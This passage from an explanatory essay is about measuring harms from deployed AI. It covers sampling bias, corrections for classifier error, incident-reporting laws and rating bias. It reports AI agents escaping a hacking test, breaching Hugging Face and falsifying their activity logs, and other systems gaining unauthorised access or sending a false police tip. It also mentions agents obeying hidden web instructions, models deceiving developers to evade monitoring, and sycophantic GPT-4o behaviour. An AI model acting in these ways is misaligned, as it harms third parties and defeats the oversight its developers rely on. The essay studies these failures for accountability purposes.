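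Automatic pop-up surveys might still overrepresent unhappy users. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises 87 papers and three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. One participant expected users to ignore these surveys unless they were unhappy. If every unhappy user had suffered a harm and nobody else answered, the survey would show a harm rate of 100%.

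The company could apply Hansen and Hurwitz's method by reviewing a random sample of transcripts from the 1,670 users who ignored the request. It would then no longer need the ratings to estimate the harm rate, though they would still be useful for learning how often users and reviewers disagree.

### Harms too rare for human reviewers

Reviewing 400 conversations is enough when one in ten is harmful. But if a harm occurs in 0.076% of conversations, a figure from the study described below, a random sample of 400 has only a 26% chance of including even one case. Estimating such a rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 126,000 conversations. Few companies would pay people to read that many, and many users would object if they did.

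Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a tool called Clio that uses language models to read conversations. A model rates each conversation against written criteria to produce counts. To show what was counted, a model also briefly describes the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings, and a model summarises each group, using illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotations. Analysts work from the counts and summaries, so they don't need to open individual transcripts.

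In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leaves users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. They analysed 1.5 million randomly sampled consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, so the results don't cover deliberate misuse.

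A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. A severe rating for "reality distortion potential" meant the chatbot had confirmed a delusion, such as belief in a government plot, or given the user fabricated information. A severe rating for vulnerability meant the user seemed to be in an acute crisis or immediate danger.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and about one in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues point out that at 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 and 300,000 conversations. The problems were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development,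 which made up about 40% of use.

These figures do not rely on user ratings or complaints. That is an advantage here because, in separate data from Claude's feedback buttons, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-ups at above-average rates.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

With 1.5 million conversations, chance alone would shift the 0.076% estimate by less than 0.005 percentage points. The classifier's mistakes could matter much more, because measurement error doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

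Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. If π is the true harm rate, the share of conversations flagged is

flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

π = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

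Suppose we run a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on all 10,000 conversations in the running example. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 450 of the 9,000 harmless ones, so the harm rate appears to be 13.5%. The correction gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85, which is the true rate of 10%.

The same mistakes distort the estimated rate far more when harm is rare. The next table assumes a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful (a true rate of 0.1%), and a sensitivity of 90%.

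| Specificity | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Apparent harm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 0.10% | 90% |

A classifier that correctly labels 99% of harmless conversations would overstate the harm rate elevenfold. The formula can correct this only if the company knows the specificity precisely. If the company believed the specificity was 99.1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. If it believed 98.9%, the corrected rate would be negative. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 hand-labelled harmless conversations, more than the company would have needed to estimate the harm rate by hand.

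There is a cheaper way. The company can have people check a random sample of the flagged conversations and find what share are right, which is called precision. Then

π = flagged × precision / sensitivity

In the 99% row, this is 1.09% × 0.083 / 0.90, or 0.1%. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on the harmful conversations that the classifier missed, which are rare among the unflagged ones. Reviewers can find more of them by sampling borderline conversations more heavily than the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

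When Sharma and colleagues validated their classifiers against human labels, over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one severity level of the human rating. This is encouraging for the scales overall, but it counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as agreement, so it doesn't show what share of the severe ratings were correct. Suppose 1% of all conversations were truly moderate and the model rated one in 20 of those as severe. Those mistakes would make up 0.05% of all conversations, or about two-thirds of the 0.076% reported as severe.

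The screening step, by contrast, lowers the estimate. It kept almost 90% of conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale. If it missed a tenth of the severe reality distortion cases, correcting for that alone would raise the estimate from 0.076% to about 0.084%. The true figure could therefore be lower or higher than the published one, though only an extremely poor classifier could make a common harm appear in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

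Human labels contain errors too. In an OpenAI evaluation, clinicians judging ChatGPT's answers to people in distress agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable only 71–77% of the time. A classifier's accuracy is measured against human labels, so no correction can make it more accurate than those labels.

### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week. This figure counts users who may be in danger, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

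To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched ChatGPT traffic for matches. It says in a footnote that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms, just as a test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods and its users' behaviour change. It published no sample size, sensitivity or specificity, so nobody outside the company can apply the correction above.

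Counting users instead of messages can also raise the false alarm rate, because each message a user sends gives the classifier another chance to be wrong. If a classifier checked messages one at a time and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 0.05% of people who sent 50 messages in a week, which is a third of OpenAI's 0.15%. OpenAI didn't explain how it got from messages to users, so this only illustrates how sensitive its figure could be to false alarms.

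In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. It described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no new estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Multiplying the earlier percentage by the new audience would give about 1.35 million people, assuming that neither the users nor their behaviour had changed.

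Before OpenAI looked for conversations involving self-harm or psychological distress, it didn't know how many there were. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes an investigations team that was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for these conversations. This is a good argument for having people read some random conversations without a checklist. If 0.05% of messages already contained signs of suicidal thinking, someone who read 6,000 random messages would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one such message.

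### Feedback in the next message

Users also react without pressing a button, by rephrasing the question, asking for clarification or pointing out a mistake. A company can look for these reactions without interrupting anyone with a survey.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied when and why users give this implicit feedback in WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. They also tested whether a model could learn from the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, as well as from whether it was positive or negative. Using the content improved performance on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They conclude that such feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

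Part of the noise probably arises because follow-up messages are hard to interpret. A user who asks for a shorter answer may be correcting a bad reply or may have forgotten to specify the length the first time. If the first request was vague, training a model against its original answer could teach it to avoid reasonable responses.

Implicit feedback also suffers from nonresponse. Someone who believes dangerous medical advice may thank the chatbot and leave, and someone who is disgusted by a reply may close the window. Counting objections would miss both. A company could still use implicit feedback by sampling more heavily from conversations in which users objected, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

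### What happens after the conversation

Even a perfect review of transcripts measures harmful conversations, not harm itself. A reviewer can see that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but usually not whether the user took it. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They also looked for signs in the conversation that it had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

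Privacy restrictions also limited them to one conversation at a time. A dependence that develops over months might look harmless in each transcript. Rao and colleagues likewise report that some effects of AI show up only with long-term tracking, which requires more logging.

A company could contact a random sample of users some weeks later and ask what they did. Many wouldn't answer, but the company would have transcripts for everyone it contacted, so it could check whether the conversations of those who answered differed from the conversations of those who didn't. It would know much more about its nonrespondents than the *Literary Digest* did. However, people who followed dangerous advice might still be less likely to answer than people who received the same advice and ignored it.

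### Privacy and access

People whose conversations are randomly sampled haven't chosen to tell the company anything, unlike those who click a rating button, and the most informative conversations are often the most private. Clio reduces the intrusion by keeping analysts away from transcripts, but this makes its results harder to check. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers on the "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", meaning that the risk to users grows as analysts see more detail.

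This trade-off can reintroduce selection bias. Sharma and colleagues state that nobody viewed user data without permission. If people can label real conversations only when the users have agreed to share them, the classifier's measured error rates apply to those users and may not apply to someone in a crisis who would never have agreed. Estimates from a random sample of 1.5 million conversations would then be corrected using error rates from a small set of volunteered ones.

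The other difficulty is that only the company has the transcripts. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. One asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance. Even a willing company may be unable to share its logs, because they contain personal data or it has promised business customers confidentiality. A company's own analysis may also leave out whole products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), for example, excludes business and education accounts.

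Companies can answer some of this without releasing transcripts. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, so other companies could apply the same criteria to their own chatbots. Two of the four researchers also work outside Anthropic. A company could go further and let an independent auditor draw the sample, check a few hundred flagged and unflagged conversations under confidentiality rules, and publish the error rates. Outsiders could then use those rates to correct a figure like OpenAI's 0.15%.

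## The case for making incident reports compulsory

Only the developer can sample its own conversations, and it can usually keep the results to itself. Supporters of compulsory reporting argue that developers know of failures that no user or journalist sees and have reasons to stay silent, so the law should make them report serious failures to a public authority.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser. When one fails, its developer may have logs of everything it did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). Public databases usually lack this material because it is sensitive and nobody has to share it. For example, if a news story revealed that an agent had sent private files to a stranger, the logs could show whether the agent had misunderstood its user or obeyed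 an instruction hidden in a web page.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a company's candid incident report could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor by showing what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. A company that reports its failures also looks less safe than a rival that says nothing. Requiring both companies to report reduces this disadvantage, but not the legal risk.

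The research organisation GovAI bases its case on how the public learned of incidents in 2026. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published that September, lists the sources as independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had broken into, and government testers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then, so GovAI concludes that the laws have important gaps.

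### Who has to report what

The European Union's AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition leaves out many harms most people would call serious, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

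In July 2026, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Few providers are likely to report under Article 73 before those dates.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

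- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

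The last of these doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition but sets a shorter deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has also passed a law requiring incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

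| Rule | Who reports | To whom, and how fast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | In force, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure) | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
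| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same computing threshold | The state, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
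| White House process | AI developers | Federal officials, "immediately" | Announced in October 2026; the published federal practices are voluntary |

The White House process began after Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website. A new federal task force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a procedure. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices. According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, so it covers much more than California's law does. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside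 auditors by the end of the month, under an accord that is also voluntary.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own AI agents, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to the test.

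An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It is less clear whether the breach fell under the fourth, which covers deception. Outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion for evaluations didn't apply. But the deception would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement.

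OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI. So one official reporting system covered the breach and another didn't, even though the company was willing to talk about it. Even the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act doesn't cover this kind of testing because of its exemption for research.

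Once the breach was public, developers looked for similar cases and found them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that these incidents at other firms "had not been previously discovered or disclosed". Mission Local reports that systems at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover those cases either.

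These cases are strong evidence that voluntary disclosure had missed important failures. But they also show that compulsory reporting is limited, because a deadline that starts at discovery has no effect until someone notices the failure. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened it only slightly.

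An absence of reports is also hard to interpret. KQED notes that other developers may have had similar incidents without revealing them. At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the state receives no reports, it could be because nothing has gone wrong, nothing has crossed the threshold, nobody looked, or a company broke the law.

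### How much selection a duty removes

A reporting duty acts most directly on disclosure, one of the six filters between a harm and a public record. It has less effect on detection and attribution, and its threshold creates a new version of the scope filter by exempting incidents that fall below it.

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 failures in a year, of which 50 are serious. Developers detect 40% of the serious failures and 40% of the rest, and without a law they disclose 5% of what they detect. The next table compares this situation with two laws that every developer obeys perfectly.

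| | Serious failures reported | Other failures reported | Total | Serious share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 1 | 19 | 20 | 5% |
| Duty to report serious failures | 20 | 19 | 39 | 51% |
| Duty to report every failure | 20 | 380 | 400 | 5% |

The narrow duty achieves its main purpose, because the authorities now learn of 20 serious failures instead of one. But it makes the reports less representative. Serious failures make up 5% of all failures and about half of the reports, so anyone who judged the usual severity of AI failures from the reports would greatly overestimate it. The broad duty fixes that, but 600 failures are still missing because no developer detected them.

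Developers also partly control their detection rates, since a company that monitors its agents less closely finds fewer failures to report. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

They also argue that computing power is a poor guide to which systems need monitoring, because an agent's danger depends on how much autonomy it has, which tools it can use and where it runs. And if a customer downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer can't see what happens. New York's law places the reporting duty on the developer, who may have nothing to report in these cases. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the whole supply chain, to include the companies that build products from such models and deploy them.

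### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The longest-running American test of compulsory reporting for automated systems is in cars. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes in which a self-driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers robotaxis and ordinary cars with features such as Tesla's Autopilot.

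NHTSA publishes the reports with a warning that some manufacturers automatically receive crash data from their cars, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A company with connected cars can therefore report more crashes because it knows about more of them. NHTSA also cautions that the counts aren't adjusted for how many vehicles each company has on the road or how far they drive. In the first data release, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla's cars are connected, so no one could tell from that figure alone whether they were more dangerous.

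A small invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Both manufacturers obey the law and report every crash they know about.

| | Maker A, connected cars | Maker B, unconnected cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 100 million | 100 million |
| Actual crashes | 400 | 800 |
| Share the maker learns of | 95% | 20% |
| Crashes reported | 380 | 160 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 4 | 8 |
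| Reported crashes per million miles | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Maker A's cars crash half as often as the other maker's, but its reported crash rate is 2.4 times as high because it is 4.75 times as likely to learn of a crash. Adjusting for mileage doesn't change this, since both fleets drove the same distance. The safer maker will look worse whenever its advantage in detecting crashes is greater than its advantage in safety.

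A regulator could correct this by checking the reports against another source. Suppose it randomly samples 100 crashes of each maker's cars from police records and finds that maker A reported 95 of them but maker B only 20. Dividing each maker's reported crash rate by the share it reported gives the true rates, 4 crashes per million miles for A and 8 for B. Because the sample is small, maker B's rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 13, but that is still enough to show that it is higher than maker A's. As with capture-recapture, the estimates will be too low if makers are more likely to learn of crashes that the police also record.

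The problem is smaller for robotaxis, because the companies that run them monitor their own fleets. But compulsory reports can still contain serious measurement errors. After a Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's first reports to NHTSA were on time but left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in 2024.

The rules can also change. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, or self-driving crashes that caused less than $1,000 of property damage and met no other reporting criterion. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported self-driving crashes per mile fell between 2024 and 2025, and the new threshold may explain some of that fall. An analyst could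 check by recounting the 2024 reports under the 2025 rule.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must already disclose their important risks, and can face legal action if they mislead investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well this duty captures harm from AI. They combined three public databases into a list of 9,001 incidents, then collected 18,229 filings from 328 registered companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. Human coders checked samples and mostly agreed.

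For 1,901 incidents, a company had filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%.

Matching incidents to warnings by type is a lenient test, because a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as disclosure if a chatbot later misleads somebody. Even when Allmendinger and colleagues counted a warning about any AI harm as a match, 26% of the incidents had none.

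Whether companies disclosed a type of risk depended heavily on who bore the harm. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system malfunctioned, made an error or came under attack, but for only 2% of those involving disinformation, damage to the news environment or concentrated power. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed the first type of risk in its filings but not the second.

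Companies may still have complied with the law, which requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A harm to Turkish newspapers may never cost Alphabet enough to matter to its investors, though the same failure could be important to investors in a small company. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. A compulsory record can therefore be strongly selective even if every company complies, because companies have to report only what meets the legal test.

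The 1.7% is also a poor estimate of how many AI incidents companies would report under a law written for that purpose. Every incident in the study had already reached a public database, so the study can't measure how many failures companies kept to themselves. It also excludes private companies, and OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Disclosure has improved somewhat, with the share of incidents that had no matching disclosure falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But most companies that had already disclosed a risk left the passage unchanged after an incident or revised it only in general terms.

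### Better reporting laws

Supporters of compulsion can accept most of this and ask for stronger laws. GovAI recommends that reporting also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, a scope that would have included the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and mandatory independent oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the existing threshold still applies.

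With lower thresholds, companies afraid of missing a deadline may report everything in vague terms, leaving officials to find the serious cases. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on a similar problem in cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer breaches later, but the link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats how officials sort incoming reports as one of the main choices California still has to make.

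GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. As with aviation's waiver, companies would have most reason to report the failures for which they most want protection. Employees are another source, since they may know what their company has decided not to report. SB 53 includes protections for them, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Members of the public can also file reports through California's portal (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports in one system. Citizen reports would help with harms that outsiders can see, but a citizen could not have reported a failed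 test inside OpenAI.

Audits deal more directly with failures that a company missed or concealed. OpenAI let outside investigators study the Hugging Face breach but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. A law could give auditors the right to choose what they examine, and require companies to keep the logs, as GovAI and Ezell et al. recommend.

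An auditor with that access could estimate how many failures go unreported. Suppose a company files 60 reports in a year, and an auditor reviewing randomly chosen logs finds 20 reportable failures. The company had detected eight of them and reported six, or 30%. If that share holds for all its failures, the company had about 200 that year, though with only 20 cases the true total could be anywhere from about 110 to 500. Of the 14 unreported failures in the sample, the company had failed to detect 12, so tougher penalties for failing to file would recover only the other two.

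Regulators would also need exposure data to turn those 200 failures into a rate. California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the company to report how many tasks its agents carried out that year. It also exempts the individual reports from public records requests, so outside researchers will have to work mainly from the anonymised yearly summary that the state must produce from January 2027.

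## Does the decision to respond depend on the harm?

Reporting laws, random samples and statistical corrections are all meant to address the concern that people who were harmed may respond at a different rate from everyone else. If ratings are missing at random, a company can correct for the gaps using its own logs. If the harm itself affects the decision to respond, the company needs outside information, such as a random sample or an audit. This distinction matters less to someone who only wants to find failures. Someone tracking trends can tolerate a link between harm and response as long as it doesn't change over time.

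Volunteered ratings can't show whether the decision to respond depends on the harm, but researchers have sometimes collected the missing ratings by asking people to rate things they hadn't chosen to rate. The cleanest experiment comes from research on recommender systems, which predict what people will like from their past ratings.

### Chosen songs and random songs

In 2006, listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, could give each song one to five stars as it played, and their ratings influenced what they heard next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) describes a study that listeners could join through a link in the player. Each participant rated ten songs, drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and was given a 30-second clip of each. The researchers compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the participants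 had already volunteered for songs in the same set.

*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) describes the two distributions for 2,361 of the listeners. When listeners chose what to rate, one star was the most common rating and five stars the second most common, so the distribution had almost two peaks. When the songs were chosen at random, each higher rating was rarer than the one below it, and very few songs got a high rating.

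The gap came mainly from which songs people rated, rather than from listeners being harsher when a researcher asked. In about 1,700 cases, the same person had rated the same song both unprompted and at a researcher's request, and the two ratings agreed well.

Marlin and colleagues also asked participants how often they rate a song they hear, depending on their opinion of it. Separately, they used both kinds of rating from 400 participants to estimate what share of the songs at each star level listeners had rated. The table matches the five opinions to the five star levels.

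| Opinion of the song | Participants who say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated share of such songs rated |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 94% | 22.5% |

Listeners were about 16 times as likely to have rated a song they would give five stars as one they would give one star. If a listener volunteered equal numbers of one-star and five-star ratings, the full set of songs would contain about 16 one-star songs for every five-star song.

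The two columns don't match for hated songs. Most people say they rate these songs very often, but they had rated hardly any. This is probably because the survey asked about songs people hear, and LaunchCast tended to play songs they liked, so they seldom had the chance to rate one they hated. Much of the selection was therefore probably in which songs LaunchCast played, before listeners decided whether to rate them.

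The experiment used randomly chosen songs, but its listeners were volunteers rather than a random sample. Marlin and colleagues also concede that different distributions don't prove that ratings are missing not at random, because a richer model of listeners' other ratings might explain the difference. They also rely on the survey, in which 65% of participants said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

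### Why ratings cluster at the extremes

In *Recommender Systems*, another paper on the same study, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) call the dip in the middle of the survey answers an "apathy effect". Listeners could influence LaunchCast's choice of songs only by rating them, so they had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the rest.

On other services, ratings clustered at one end. About 90% of YouTube's ratings were the maximum five stars. Viewers may have liked nearly everything, but people also tend to watch what they expect to enjoy, and they may be more likely to rate a video if they enjoy it. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right. Marlin and colleagues expect the form of the bias to depend on what people gain by rating, which varies with the service's design.

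The factor of 16 may not apply to chatbots, because LaunchCast listeners under-reported what they disliked, whereas Morandi and Viswanathan describe dissatisfied chatbot users as over-represented. In either case, an apathy effect would make harm harder to measure, because a conversation that leaves someone slightly misinformed is unlikely to provoke a strong opinion.

### What correction achieved

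Volunteered ratings can also make a worse system look better. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compared two flawed predictors in a simulation with film ratings. One predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the other predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films, a much milder error. The simulated users seldom rated films they disliked, so their ratings revealed few of the first predictor's errors and made it look better than the second.

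| Predictor's mistake | True average error | Error measured on volunteered ratings | Error after weighting by known propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 5 stars to some 1-star films | 0.102 stars | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Gives 5 stars to some 4-star films | 0.026 stars | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Almost nobody had rated the films that the worse predictor got wrong, so on the volunteered ratings it appeared to be about 16 times as accurate as the better one. Inverse-probability weighting fixed this, but it used the probability of each response, which was known in the simulation and has to be estimated for real users.

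Schnabel and colleagues did this in two ways. For the Yahoo songs, they let the propensity depend on the rating itself:

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

The volunteered ratings provide every term on the right side of the equation except P(r stars), the share of all songs that listeners would give r stars. To estimate that share, the researchers set aside 5% of the random-song ratings, or about 2,700. They trained a model on the weighted volunteered ratings and tested it on the remaining random ones. Its mean squared error was 0.99, which was 48% lower than the 1.89 for the same kind of model trained without weights.

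In the second test, the researchers asked 290 online workers to browse a simulated shop for the coat they most wanted, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. They estimated propensities only from known characteristics, such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour, without using any random ratings. Weighting reduced the error by 9%, from 1.20 to 1.09.

This comparison fits the view that adjusting for known characteristics removes only part of the bias when people's opinions affect what they rate. It isn't a clean test, because the coat ratings may have had less bias to begin with.

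In a closer comparison from the Yahoo study, Marlin and colleagues fixed the response rates at values estimated from a few thousand random ratings by the 400 participants, and their model's average error on random songs fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71. When the model had to learn the rates from the volunteered ratings, about 218,000 of them, it still beat the uncorrected version, but its error stayed well above 0.71 even if the researchers gave it the right rates as a strong prior. It tended to settle on a solution in which nearly every missing rating was two stars.

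A company could apply the same method to a chatbot by having reviewers label random conversations. But unlike listeners, who know best whether they like a song, chatbot users may not know that an answer has harmed them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

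OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and these users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured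 it. It chose to rely on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions.

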